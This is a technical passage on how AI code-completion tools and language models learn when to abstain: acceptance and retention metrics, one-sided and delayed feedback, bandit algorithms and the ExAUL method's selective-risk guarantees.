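GitHub made nearly the same trade-off in its November release as Cursor did, but it used a grader for reinforcement learning and live tests to choose between finished models. Inception Labs trained on recorded acceptances and rejections using KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each suggestion. Training on live feedback every two hours is evidently one of several ways to get a model that makes fewer suggestions, and none of these companies compared its method with the others'.

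The April release shows that more acceptances do not always mean happier developers. The accept rate and the implied total number of acceptances both rose, yet developers told GitHub that they were seeing too many suggestions, and the May release showed fewer.

### Accepted code that does not last

Acceptance, like satisfaction, is weak evidence that a suggestion was right. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. Developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) found that, of 452 accepted autocomplete suggestions, programmers kept 13.7% intact in the final code and discarded 62.2%.

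Deletion doesn't prove that the code was wrong. A developer may accept a long suggestion for the sake of one line, or change plans. Code that survives may also contain unnoticed faults, and Liang, Bairathi and colleagues had no tests to check it. Still, both studies show that developers often press Tab on a momentary judgment, and Cursor's simplified reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion whether or not the developer keeps the code.

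This can move the threshold for showing a suggestion. Suppose developers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, and a quarter of the accepted ones contain a bug, with a penalty of 3 points for the work of finding and fixing it. The simple reward averages +0.15, so the model learns to show these suggestions. Counting the bugs, each accepted suggestion is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.19 on average. Showing one is then worth 0.4 × (−0.19) − 0.6 × 0.25, or about −0.22, so the model should not show them. More feedback of the same kind would not correct this, because developers press the same key to accept sound and faulty code.

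According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible accept rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that developers have accepted and not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes.

Counting accepted suggestions and counting retained characters can lead to different conclusions about a model. In one of the randomised trials in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, a new model replaced two older ones with no change to the editor's settings. The number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the number of characters accepted and still present 30 seconds later fell by 13.27%. A reward that gave a fixed amount for each acceptance would not have reflected this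 drop. Counting retained characters favours longer suggestions, which raise the count even if developers keep the same fraction of each. Even five minutes is too short to expose most bugs.

Like selective risk, the accept rate can improve just because a model abstains more. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* (February 2026) warns that the result may be a model that "only shows up once an hour". Cognition instead held the frequency of predictions constant and tried to maximise the total amount of code that developers accepted. Cursor's reward offers some protection against excessive silence, because a model that withholds a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives up 0.15 points on average, even though withholding it might raise the accept rate.

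### Counting the time spent reading

The −0.25 in Cursor's reward stands for the cost of an interruption, and Jackson and colleagues chose it to produce the threshold they wanted. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tried to derive that cost from the time people spend reading. Their system completed words in ordinary messages, and they measured its reward in units of the time it takes to type one character. For a suggestion of *L* characters, the reward was

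(1 − α)*L* − β if the user accepts it, and −α*L* − β if the user ignores it.

Here α is the time to read one character and β is the time to move the eyes to the suggestion and back. Showing nothing earned 0. The average reward for showing a suggestion is *pL* − α*L* − β, so the system should show it when

*p* > α + β/*L*.

With the initial values of 40/521 for α and 60/521 for β, the threshold is about 11% for a four-character suggestion and 8% for a twenty-character one. Longer suggestions can be shown at a lower chance of acceptance because looking at a suggestion takes the same effort however much typing it saves.

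Chitnis and colleagues then tested the reward in simulation, with an idealised user who made no typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion. They found no evidence that reinforcement learning made this user faster than a fixed confidence threshold did. In principle, a system that looks ahead can do better by waiting for another letter before it suggests a word. But on 500 common words, the best policies under the two approaches differed in at most about 2% of situations, and only when the penalty for reading a suggestion was several times what they had assumed.

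When Chitnis and colleagues measured nine real people, reading a suggestion took even less time, about 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing and 50 if it did not, regardless of its length. At the typing speed the researchers had assumed, about half a second per character, those reading times would justify showing a four-letter completion with less than a 5% chance of being right. Code takes longer to read than a common word, so this figure doesn't apply to it directly. But it suggests that a threshold as high as 25% has to be justified mainly by other harms, such as broken concentration, which neither timing the typing nor logging acceptances would measure. The researchers recommend that later work aim at users' satisfaction and convenience as well as speed.

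### Training on examples of silence

Developers of these models can also teach abstention by including training examples where the right output is no edit. The proportion of these examples matters because a model can suggest too little or too much. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are finished sets of changes submitted for review. These contained almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone, and they lacked the half-finished code that developers edit all day. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Google had the opposite problem with a tool that adjusts pasted code. According to *Smart Paste* (2025), early versions were trained only on pastes that needed fixing and made too many suggestions. Developers had made no nearby edits after 28% of pastes, and adding these cases to the training data reduced the excess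 suggestions.

The 2026 Copilot model was trained with both examples and rewards. No-edit cases made up 45% of the data in the first stage, where the model learned to imitate good responses. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader was more lenient towards silence than towards suggestions. When the reference answer was no edit, silence earned a reward of 1 and any edit earned 0. When the reference answer was an edit, a suggestion needed a quality score of at least 0.8 to earn the reward, but a separate judge could approve silence with a score of 0.5. The developers had found that models did better with real users when training was lenient towards abstaining in ambiguous cases.

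Live feedback still entered the process through the grader. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent revised the grader's instructions so that its verdicts better matched recorded signals such as acceptances and dismissals. This lets a company reuse old logs, which would be off-policy if it trained the model on them directly. The written criteria can also cover faults that a developer might miss. However, the grader inherits some of the weaknesses of acceptance as a measure.

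The team also used these records to study when the model abstained, separately from the quality of its suggestions. They collected situations in which developers had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, and checked where the new model would suggest nothing. After the first stage of training, it abstained 1.59 times as often in the rejected cases as in the accepted ones. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the ratio was 2.23 for a version that did not yet handle ordinary completion. The model had become better at choosing when to abstain, at least as judged by developers' past keypresses.

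Editors can withhold some unhelpful suggestions without any learning. Copilot's editor sometimes showed an ignored suggestion again in a different form, so the team added a rule to stop it. In a randomised trial, the rule reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.40%, with no significant change in acceptances. Both groups used the same model, so the result is clearer evidence for showing fewer suggestions than any comparison between two models.

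*Edit Recommendation* (2026) kept the separate filter, training one for chat systems. A model predicts what change the user will ask for next, and the filter decides whether to display the predictions. The filter could not decide reliably from the conversation alone and also had to see the predicted requests. The system therefore has to generate predictions it never shows, although a list of five cost only about $0.0006. The researchers did not test the system with users.

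No single threshold suits every developer. In Cognition's interviews, some developers called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough". A model trained on pooled logs from both groups would learn a compromise between them. Cognition decided to let developers set the level themselves, and GitHub has said it is exploring suggestions that become more or less frequent depending on how each developer responds.

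## Learning when abstaining hides the outcome

Cursor's logs show whether developers wanted the suggestions they saw, but not whether they would have wanted the ones the editor withheld. This is one-sided feedback, meaning that the system can learn whether an answer was right only if it gives that answer. It is a kind of bandit feedback, the general term for feedback on only the action taken.

When a learner sees outcomes only for the questions it answers, a few early mistakes can make it abstain permanently. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time, and the abstention threshold is 25%, as in Cursor's simplified reward. Answering is the right policy and earns 0.15 points per question on average. If a learner that doesn't know the 40% figure tries three of these questions, the chance that it gets all three wrong is 0.6³, or about 22%. If it then stops answering,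 it gets no more evidence, and its estimate stays at 0%. Over the next 10,000 such questions it gives up about 1,500 points, and the loss doesn't appear in the interaction log.

Feedback from use corrects overconfidence but can leave excessive caution in place indefinitely. If the true success rate is 10% and the learner starts out too optimistic, every further answer adds evidence, and the observed rate soon drops below 25%.

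A longer trial reduces the risk of lock-in. If the learner waits for 20 answers before deciding, the chance that fewer than a quarter of them are right is about 5%. But a product that handles 1,000 such kinds of question would still permanently stop answering about 50 of them. Longer trials also produce more errors on questions where the model should have abstained. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 18 of the 20 answers will be wrong.

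### Apple tasting and selective labels

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) studied one-sided feedback, which they called "apple tasting" because a taster finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives spam filtering as a common example. If a filter lets a junk message through, the user can mark it as spam, but a user who never opens the spam folder will not report a good message the filter put there.

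*Apple Tasting* (2023) formalizes the problem with a learner that predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. Researchers judge such a learner by its regret, the gap between its total loss and that of the best fixed rule in some set. A set of rules is learnable if regret grows more slowly than the number of items, so average regret per item shrinks towards zero.

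Apple tasting is fairly easy when one of the rules is never wrong. Suppose there are ten rules, including the perfect one. The learner tastes an apple whenever at least one remaining rule labels it good. If the apple is bad, the learner discards every rule that labeled it good. The perfect rule always remains, so the learner never rejects a good apple and tastes at most nine bad ones. This strategy uses no randomness, whereas earlier general algorithms for apple tasting relied on it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proved that a learner can do without randomness for any set of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting.

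A language model rarely has a perfect rule for when to abstain. It may answer 40% of the questions that look alike to it correctly, so a learner that discarded a rule after one failure would again abstain on questions it should answer.

A related problem occurs when a system returns several candidates and observes the right item only if it is among them. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* studies this problem in settings such as document retrieval. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* extends it to settings where an adversary reacts to the learner's past choices.

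Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) described the same gap in records of human decisions and called it the "selective labels problem". A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail, so a researcher can test a prediction algorithm only on defendants whom judges released. Those defendants may differ from the ones judges detained in ways that the records omit, such as how they behaved in court, so adjusting for the recorded facts may not remove the bias.

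Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges. If courts assign cases roughly at random, a lenient judge's decisions show what happens when the sort of defendants whom stricter judges keep in jail are released. A developer could similarly assign users at random to two versions of a model, one more willing to answer than the other. The log of the more willing version would include outcomes for the kinds of question that the cautious version declines.

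### What each decision reveals

Cortes and colleagues represented the missing information as a feedback graph. Their learner chooses among "experts", each of which combines a rule for predicting with a rule for abstaining. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one, and a fixed amount *c* between 0 and 1 for abstaining. If the learner predicts, it sees the true label and can calculate every expert's loss. If it abstains, it knows only that the loss is *c* for every expert that also abstains.

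The graph has an arrow from one expert to another if following the first reveals the second's loss. Suppose that on the current question experts A, B and C would predict, while D and E would abstain. Arrows run from A, B and C to all five experts. Arrows from D and E run only to D and E, because following either does not reveal the losses of A, B or C. The graph changes if the experts split differently on the next question.

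The EXP3-ABS algorithm gives each expert a weight, draws one at random in proportion to the weights, and then lowers the weights of experts with high losses. Before updating the weights, it divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A loss that the algorithm had a 10% chance of seeing counts ten times as much, which makes up on average for the nine times in ten when the algorithm misses it.

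For *K* experts and *T* questions, Cortes and colleagues proved that the regret of EXP3-ABS is at most

√(2(*c*² + 1)*T* ln *K*).

With 1,000 experts, 10,000 questions and *c* = 0.3, the bound is about 388, or 0.04 per question. The bound for a standard bandit algorithm, which sees only the loss of the expert it follows, grows with √*K*. EXP3-ABS does much better because one answer provides information about all the experts, and it knows the loss from abstaining without having to try it. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* also assumes that the value of abstaining is known in advance, and sets it at zero. Its reward bounds can be significantly better than those of Exp4, a classical algorithm for bandits with expert advice.

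Averaging the observed losses would give biased results. Suppose an expert abstains on half the questions, losing 0.3 each time, and predicts on the other half with an average loss of 0.1. Its true average loss is 0.2. A learner that has been abstaining on every question observes only the losses of 0.3, so this expert seems no better than one that never answers. Cortes and colleagues found that this kind of bias prevents a straightforward extension of an existing algorithm, UCB-N. They designed a replacement, UCB-GT, which outperformed an unbiased but more limited version of UCB-N on artificial and real data.

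Learning a flexible boundary between answering and abstaining is much harder than choosing from a fixed list of experts. When Cortes and colleagues allowed any sufficiently smooth rule over *d* input features, the main term in their regret bound for *T* questions grew as *T* to the power (*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2). Ignoring constants, after a million questions this term gives an average regret of about 0.01 with one feature and about 0.32 with ten. This is a good reason to summarise a question in a single confidence score before learning where to abstain.

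### Answering a random sample

A developer can estimate how often a model would correctly answer the questions it declines by making it answer a random sample of them. Suppose the model would abstain on 10,000 questions, and the developer has it answer a random 2%. If 80 of the 200 answers are right, the estimated success rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%, well above the 25% threshold, so the model should start answering these questions.

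Inverse-probability weighting gives the same estimate. The developer had a 2% chance of forcing an answer to each question, so each forced answer represents 50 questions, and 80 right answers represent 4,000 out of 10,000. The weights matter more when the developer samples some questions less often than others. Suppose 8,000 of the questions are about code and 2,000 are about medicine, and the developer forces answers to 2% of the code questions and 1% of the medical ones.

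| Kind of question | Questions | Forced answers | Right | Weight | Estimated right if all answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,000 | 160 | 72 | 50 | 3,600 |
| Medicine | 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 180 | 76 | | 4,000 |

The unweighted success rate is 76/180, or 42%, which is too high because the sample contains too few medical questions. The weighted estimate is 40%, but it becomes less stable as the sampling rate falls, since one more right answer about medicine would add 100 to the total.

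In the original example, 120 of the 200 users would get a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have withheld. With Cursor's simplified reward, the group gains 30 points, because the 80 right answers earn 60 and the 120 wrong ones lose 30. If the true success rate were 10%, the group would lose 30 points. The developer cannot know beforehand whether the group will gain or lose, and most of the benefit goes to later users. Labelling the forced answers as guesses would reduce the harm, but it might also change how people use and rate them.

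With the stakes from the earlier dose example, where a wrong answer loses 99 points, the same 200 answers would lose 11,800 points, so some errors are too harmful to learn from in this way.

The example also assumes that the developer learns the outcome of all 200 answers. At the 0.6% rating rate that Nam and colleagues found, 200 forced answers would produce about one rating. Collecting 200 ratings would take about 33,000 forced answers, more than three times the number of questions the model had declined.

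Alternatively, the developer can have the model write an answer, keep it from the user, and have a person or a stronger model judge it. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) calculated how limiting such feedback affects regret in a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models. If the system can check *m* of *T* prompts, its regret grows roughly as *T*/√*m*. Checking 1% of prompts therefore leads to about ten times as much regret as checking them all. Their algorithm also requests feedback on the most informative old prompts. Otherwise, it might never check some types of prompt.

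*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) also gives the learner some choice, letting it pick which item to classify next, but predicting 0 still brings no feedback. A judge who grades withheld answers removes this one-sidedness altogether if the judge can tell whether the answers are right. Answers to factual questions with a reference answer can be graded much like a test. For questions about what a user needs or intends, the user may be the only reliable judge.

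### ExAUL and its loss

*A Regret Perspective on Online Selective Generation* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies the bandit approach to language models. Its algorithm, ExAUL, learns a cutoff on a confidence score without changing the model. In most of the experiments, the score measures self-consistency. The model produces five more responses, and a second model checks how far they support the answer. The user sees the answer if its score reaches the cutoff, and "I don't know" otherwise.

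ExAUL treats 1,000 possible cutoffs between 0 and 1 as the arms of a bandit problem, meaning the options among which the learner chooses. The developer sets α, the highest selective risk they will tolerate. Each question then produces one of three losses:

- 0 for a right answer
- λ for a wrong answer
- 1 + λα for abstaining.

The 1 penalises low coverage, and λ sets how much selective risk matters by comparison. Lee and colleagues set λ to √*T* and divide every loss by 1 + λ to keep it between 0 and 1.

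These losses imply a threshold on the chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, answering loses λ(1 − *p*) on average, so it beats abstaining when

1 − *p* < α + 1/λ.

Since 1/λ is small, ExAUL's losses are lowest when the model answers only those questions where its chance of error is below about α. This is stricter than keeping the average error rate at α. The calibrated model from earlier had 200 questions at 95% confidence, 300 at 70% and 500 at 40%. If the developer tolerates 20% selective risk, the model could answer all 500 questions in the first two groups and get exactly 20% of them wrong. But each question in the 70% group has a 30% chance of error, so the loss is lowest when the model answers only the 200 easiest questions. Coverage is then 20% instead of 50%, and selective risk is 5%.

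### Feedback unlocking

ExAUL draws a cutoff at random for each question, favouring those with low estimated losses. A standard bandit algorithm would update only the estimate for the cutoff it drew. Lee and colleagues noticed that one outcome also reveals the losses of many other cutoffs, and they call this "feedback unlocking".

Suppose there are five cutoffs and an answer has a score of 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses λ = 10, α = 0.2 and unscaled losses, so a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and abstaining has a loss of 3.

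| Cutoff | Decision at a score of 0.6 | Update after drawing 0.3, if the answer is wrong | Update after drawing 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Answer | 10 | None |
| 0.3 | Answer | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | Answer | 10 | None |
| 0.7 | Abstain | None | 3 |
| 0.9 | Abstain | None | 3 |

If ExAUL draws 0.3, it shows the answer and learns that it is wrong. Cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5 would have shown the same answer, so they would have had the same loss. If ExAUL draws 0.9, it abstains, and all it can infer is that 0.7 would have abstained too. Unlocking does not reveal whether a hidden answer was right. (After an answer, ExAUL could also update 0.7 and 0.9, because abstaining always loses 3. The graph in Cortes and colleagues' work includes this information, but ExAUL does not use it.)

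ExAUL then divides each loss by the combined probability of the cutoffs that would have revealed it. If all five cutoffs are equally likely, the model has a 60% chance of answering, so the loss of 10 becomes 10/0.6, or about 16.7. If the lowest three cutoffs had a combined probability of only 2%, the loss would count 50 times, like the forced answers in the earlier example. ExAUL adds a small constant to the probability before dividing, which limits the noise from rare answers but biases the estimates slightly.

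Because of the random draw, ExAUL still answers occasionally when it mostly abstains, so it needs no separate rule to force answers. With a policy gradient, updates shrink when the model almost always abstains, which slows its recovery. Dividing by the probability largely prevents this but adds noise.

### From regret to selective risk

Lee and colleagues' bounds show how much unlocking helps. The table gives the main term of each bound for *N* = 1,000 cutoffs and *T* = 30,000 questions, the values they used in many of their experiments. "Full feedback" means the learner finds out whether the answer was right even when it abstains.

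| Feedback | Main term of the regret bound | Total | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | √(*T* ln *N*/2) | 322 | 0.01 |
| One-sided, with unlocking | 4√(*T* ln *N*) | 1,821 | 0.06 |
| One-sided, without unlocking | 2√(2*TN* ln *N*) | 40,717 | 1.36 |

The loss on each question is at most 1, so the bound without unlocking guarantees nothing at this length. That bound would take about 15 million questions to reach the 0.06 that ExAUL guarantees after 30,000. The bounds hold even if someone chooses each question in response to ExAUL's past decisions, but they assume that the harm from any error is limited and that feedback arrives before the next question.

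A developer cares about selective risk more than regret, so Lee and colleagues proved a lemma that converts one into the other. Suppose ExAUL answers *A* questions and gets *W* of them wrong. Its total loss before scaling is λ*W* + (*T* − *A*)(1 + λα). One of the 1,000 cutoffs always abstains, with a total loss of *T*(1 + λα). If ExAUL's regret is *R*, its loss can exceed that of any fixed cutoff by at most (1 + λ)*R*, so

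λ*W* − *A*(1 + λα) ≤ (1 + λ)*R*.

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

*W* − α*A* ≤ (1 + 1/λ)*R* + *A*/λ.

The left-hand side is the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows. With λ = √*T*, both terms on the right grow no faster than √*T*, so if ExAUL keeps answering a steady share of questions, its selective risk cannot stay above α by any fixed amount.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many questions. Suppose ExAUL answers half of 30,000 questions with a target selective risk of 20%. With 95% confidence, the full bound allows about 2,170 excess errors among the 15,000 answers, so selective risk could be as high as 34%. After 3 million questions, the possible excess falls to about 1.4 percentage points. When ExAUL answers very few questions, the bound puts almost no limit on its selective risk, since a few early errors can dominate the average.

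### Experiments with simulated feedback

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers. The feedback came from GPT-5.4-nano, which compared each answer with the reference answer, rather than from real users. In a separate test on ASQA, a set of questions that need longer answers, GPT-5.4-nano wrote the responses, split them into 3,528 claims and judged each claim. ExAUL then decided which claims to keep.

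| Method | Selective risk, Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 | Selective risk, Natural Questions, Llama | Selective risk, ASQA claims | Coverage, ASQA claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20% | 20% | 30% | |
| Never abstain | 28.2% | 44.8% | 47.8% | 100% |
| One-sided, without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% | 35.6% | 58.5% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% | 25.4% | 31.8% |
| Full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% | 21.1% | 26.3% |

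ExAUL met the target in all three columns, while the same approach without unlocking missed it in all three. ExAUL did far better than its guarantee required, since the guarantee would have allowed both Natural Questions figures to be well above 20%.

The drawback appears in the coverage column. About 52 of every 100 ASQA claims were right. ExAUL kept 24 of these and 8 wrong ones, so it discarded more than half of the correct claims. The learner with full feedback kept even fewer claims and ended 9 points below the permitted risk. This is consistent with the strict loss, which penalises answering a question whose own chance of error is above the target, even when the average risk would stay within it.

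The researchers also changed the questions during a run by switching once between TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, alternating between them every 3,000 questions, or shifting gradually from one to the other. When they switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions using GPT-5.4 and a 10% target, selective risk rose sharply for the learner without unlocking, while ExAUL kept it under control. When they switched between general questions and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ExAUL stayed close to its target and abstained more on the medical questions.

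An overall target can hide large differences between kinds of question. In runs of 60,000 questions with a 10% target, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did. Across both models and all the mixtures, selective risk was about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the datasets rather than a failure of the learner. But someone who asks mostly the harder kind of question would still see about twice the error rate the developer set. ExAUL uses a single cutoff for all questions, and Lee and colleagues suggest making it depend on context in later work.

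In the dialogue tests, GPT-5.4-mini played a user who asked GPT-5.4 about encyclopedia passages and changed the subject after at most ten questions. A second copy of GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. Lee and colleagues report that the method also controlled selective risk in dialogue.

They then instructed GPT-5.4-mini to make ExAUL fail. It could see which answers ExAUL had accepted and had the information that ExAUL was adapting a cutoff, but it had no information about the algorithm or the score. It began with hard questions, and ExAUL responded by abstaining more. It then mixed questions that GPT-5.4 answered wrongly with high confidence with easy ones on which GPT-5.4 had low confidence. ExAUL kept selective risk below the 20% target over 15,000 questions. The questions were chosen to cause failure, so the test was tougher than ordinary use in that respect, but an adversary with access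 to the scoring method might have raised selective risk more.

Real feedback contains mistakes, so Lee and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random on Natural Questions. With up to 10% flipped, selective risk was at most 0.8 points above the 20% target, and with 20% flipped it was at most 2.9 points above. But users' mistakes are unlikely to be random, because people are most likely to approve a wrong answer when it is plausible, and the model may well be confident in the same answers. The simulated feedback also covered every answer ExAUL showed, whereas real users rate very few.

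ExAUL learns a cutoff on a confidence score, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. Any cutoff shows either all of these answers or none of them. If the developer sets a target error rate below 14.8%, ExAUL therefore moves towards abstaining on everything, including the 85% of top-scoring answers that are right. More feedback does not fix this, because ExAUL changes neither the score nor what the model knows.

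## Outcomes that arrive late or are later reversed

ExAUL's guarantee assumes that each outcome arrives before the next question. In real use, an outcome can arrive weeks late, never arrive, or arrive and later prove wrong. For example, when a coding agent writes a patch, the build may fail overnight, after the agent has written fifty more patches. A user who finds the patch useless may delete it without telling anyone. Or the build may pass, but a colleague may undo the patch three weeks later because it corrupts data.

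Waiting is enough to get the result of the overnight build, but someone has to look for the silent deletion. If a colleague reverts a patch that passed, the developer has to change a label the model has already learned from.

### How delay adds to regret

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses a learner that keeps making decisions while it waits for outcomes. Each outcome has a timestamp, so the learner can match it to the right decision even if outcomes arrive out of order. The harm from delay depends on *G*, the largest number of outcomes the learner is waiting for at once. It also depends on whether the outcomes are random, with a fixed success rate for each kind of question, or adversarial, meaning someone may choose them to make the learner do as badly as possible.

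Let *f*(*n*) be the bound on regret after *n* questions without delay. In the random setting, delay adds to it, and the new bound is

*f*(*n*) + a constant × *G*.

Late evidence is as useful here as timely evidence because the success rates have not changed in the meantime. The delay causes a one-time loss from the decisions the learner made without that evidence.

In the adversarial setting, delay multiplies regret. Joulani and colleagues proved this bound with an algorithm called BOLD, which runs many copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy answers one question and then waits for the outcome before it answers another. If every copy is waiting, BOLD creates a new one. No copy ever experiences a delay, so each keeps its usual guarantee, but it learns from only a fraction of the questions. With *G* + 1 copies, the total is at most

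(*G* + 1) × *f*(*n*/(*G* + 1)).

If *f*(*n*) grows as √*n*, this is √(*G* + 1) times the regret without delay.

Suppose a product receives 10,000 questions a week, each outcome takes exactly a week to arrive, and the developer updates the model weekly. Just before an update, the model has not learned from any of the past two weeks' answers, so *G* is about 20,000. In the table, *f*(*n*) is √*n* and every hidden constant is 1.

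| Questions answered | Regret per question, no delay | Random setting | Adversarial setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (about two years) | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 10 million (about 19 years) | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

For a model updated weekly, the delay adds a fixed total penalty in the random setting, which matters less the longer the product runs. In the adversarial setting, the delay makes the model perform about 140 times worse, however long the product runs.

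Real use usually falls between the two, with long stable periods and occasional sudden changes. Suppose a software library changes its interface, and the model's accuracy on questions about it drops from 90% to 40%. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, each answer now loses 0.2 points on average. With 500 such questions a week, the model can lose about 200 points over two weeks before an update includes the first bad outcomes. That loss is tolerable once a year, but if interfaces change every two weeks, the model's threshold for abstaining is always out of date.

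Updating more often would help, but even a two-hour interval, like Cursor's, would reduce *G* only to just over 10,000, because outcomes would still take a week to arrive.

BOLD is useful mainly for the proof, because in this example it would need about 20,000 copies of the learner, each answering about 50 of the first million questions. Joulani and colleagues also modified UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, to handle delay in the random setting with far less computation. They did not know whether their adversarial bound was the best possible when the learner gets only partial feedback, as an abstaining model does. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites later "best-of-both-worlds" bandit algorithms, which aim for good guarantees in both the random and adversarial settings without advance information about which one applies.

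The adversarial theorem also assumes that the delay does not depend on the learner's action. Abstention breaks this assumption because the developer can record a reward of 0 for "I don't know" at once but has to wait for the result of an answer. If the delay is constant, say a week, the developer could restore the assumption by holding back the zeros for a week too. For random outcomes, Joulani and colleagues allow the delay to depend on the action.

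A few very late outcomes do little harm. If delays are random and independent, *G* is on average at most

*m* + 2 ln *n* + √(4*m* ln *n*) + 1,

where *m* is the average delay, counted in questions. For an average delay of 20,000 and a million questions, this comes to about 21,080, barely more than the average itself. But the result requires *m* to be finite. If any fixed share of outcomes never arrives, the average delay is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

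### Silence is not success

Online advertisers have worked on a similar problem for years. They want to predict the chance that someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy something, which they call a conversion. The purchase may come days after the click. Yasui and Fujita (2020) explain in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* that some future buyers are therefore counted as non-buyers when the advertiser gathers its training data. The model then learns a conversion rate that is too low.

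Reports that a chatbot's answer was wrong arrive after a delay. Counting every unreported answer as correct makes the estimated error rate too low, so it looks as if the model should abstain less often than it really should.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 10% are wrong. Users eventually report half of the errors, and half of those reports arrive within a week. On day seven, the developer has 250 reports, so the error rate appears to be 2.5%. The table continues the example, with half of the remaining reports arriving in each later week.

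| Time since the answers | Reports so far | Apparent error rate | Chance that an unreported answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Day 7 | 250 | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Day 14 | 375 | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Day 28 | 469 | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| After all reports | 500 | 5% | 5.3% |

A week of silence is weak evidence that an answer was right, since it lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 7.7%. Waiting longer gives late outcomes time to arrive, but the apparent error rate still never rises above 5%.

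The gap between the apparent and true success rates can reverse the decision to answer. If an error does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. At the apparent success rate of 97.5%, answering seems to gain 0.975 − 0.025 × 19 = 0.5 points on average, but at the true rate of 90%, it loses 1 point.

The correction is to divide the apparent rate by the chance that an error has produced a report by now:

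true error rate = apparent error rate / (share ever reported × share of reports arrived).

On day seven this gives 2.5%/(0.5 × 0.5) = 10%. The calculation requires estimates of both numbers in the denominator.

The developer can follow old answers until reports about them stop coming in, then use that history to estimate what share of the reports about newer answers has arrived. This assumes that reports about new answers arrive at the same pace as reports about old ones, which may not be true after the product adds a more prominent feedback button.

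The share of errors that users ever report cannot be estimated from the interaction log alone. If 5% of answers eventually draw a report, 10% of answers could be wrong, with users reporting half of those, or 20% could be wrong, with users reporting a quarter. Waiting longer or collecting more traffic would not distinguish the two cases.

To estimate the error rate, the developer has to check a random sample of answers, whether or not users complained about them. If 100 of 1,000 checked answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. If users had reported 50 of those 100 errors, the developer can also estimate that users report about half of all errors, and apply that estimate to later answers.

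The correction can still mislead if users report some kinds of error more than others. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of questions about code and history, and gets 10% of each wrong. Users report 80% of the code errors, because the program crashes, but only 20% of the history errors, which is 50% of errors overall. If the developer assumes that users report 50% of errors in each subject, the estimated error rate is 16% for code and 4% for history. The model would then learn to abstain too often on code and too rarely on history, where users are less able to catch its errors.

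If users also wrongly report 1% of the right answers as errors, at the same pace as they report real errors, the apparent error rate on day seven rises to 2.95% and the corrected rate to 11.8%.

### Modelling the delay

Much of this work starts from Olivier Chapelle's 2014 paper on delayed feedback in display advertising. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes Chapelle's approach, which treats a click with no purchase yet as unlabelled instead of negative. One model predicts the chance that a purchase ever follows, and a second predicts how long it takes. Advertisers train the two together, then keep only the first.

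Applied to error reports, let *p* be the chance that an answer ever draws a report, and suppose that reports arrive with an exponentially distributed delay at rate λ. A report that arrives after *d* days has likelihood

*p* × λe^(−λ*d*).

If *t* days have passed without a report, there may be no report coming, or it may still be on its way. The likelihood of silence is therefore

(1 − *p*) + *p*e^(−λ*t*).

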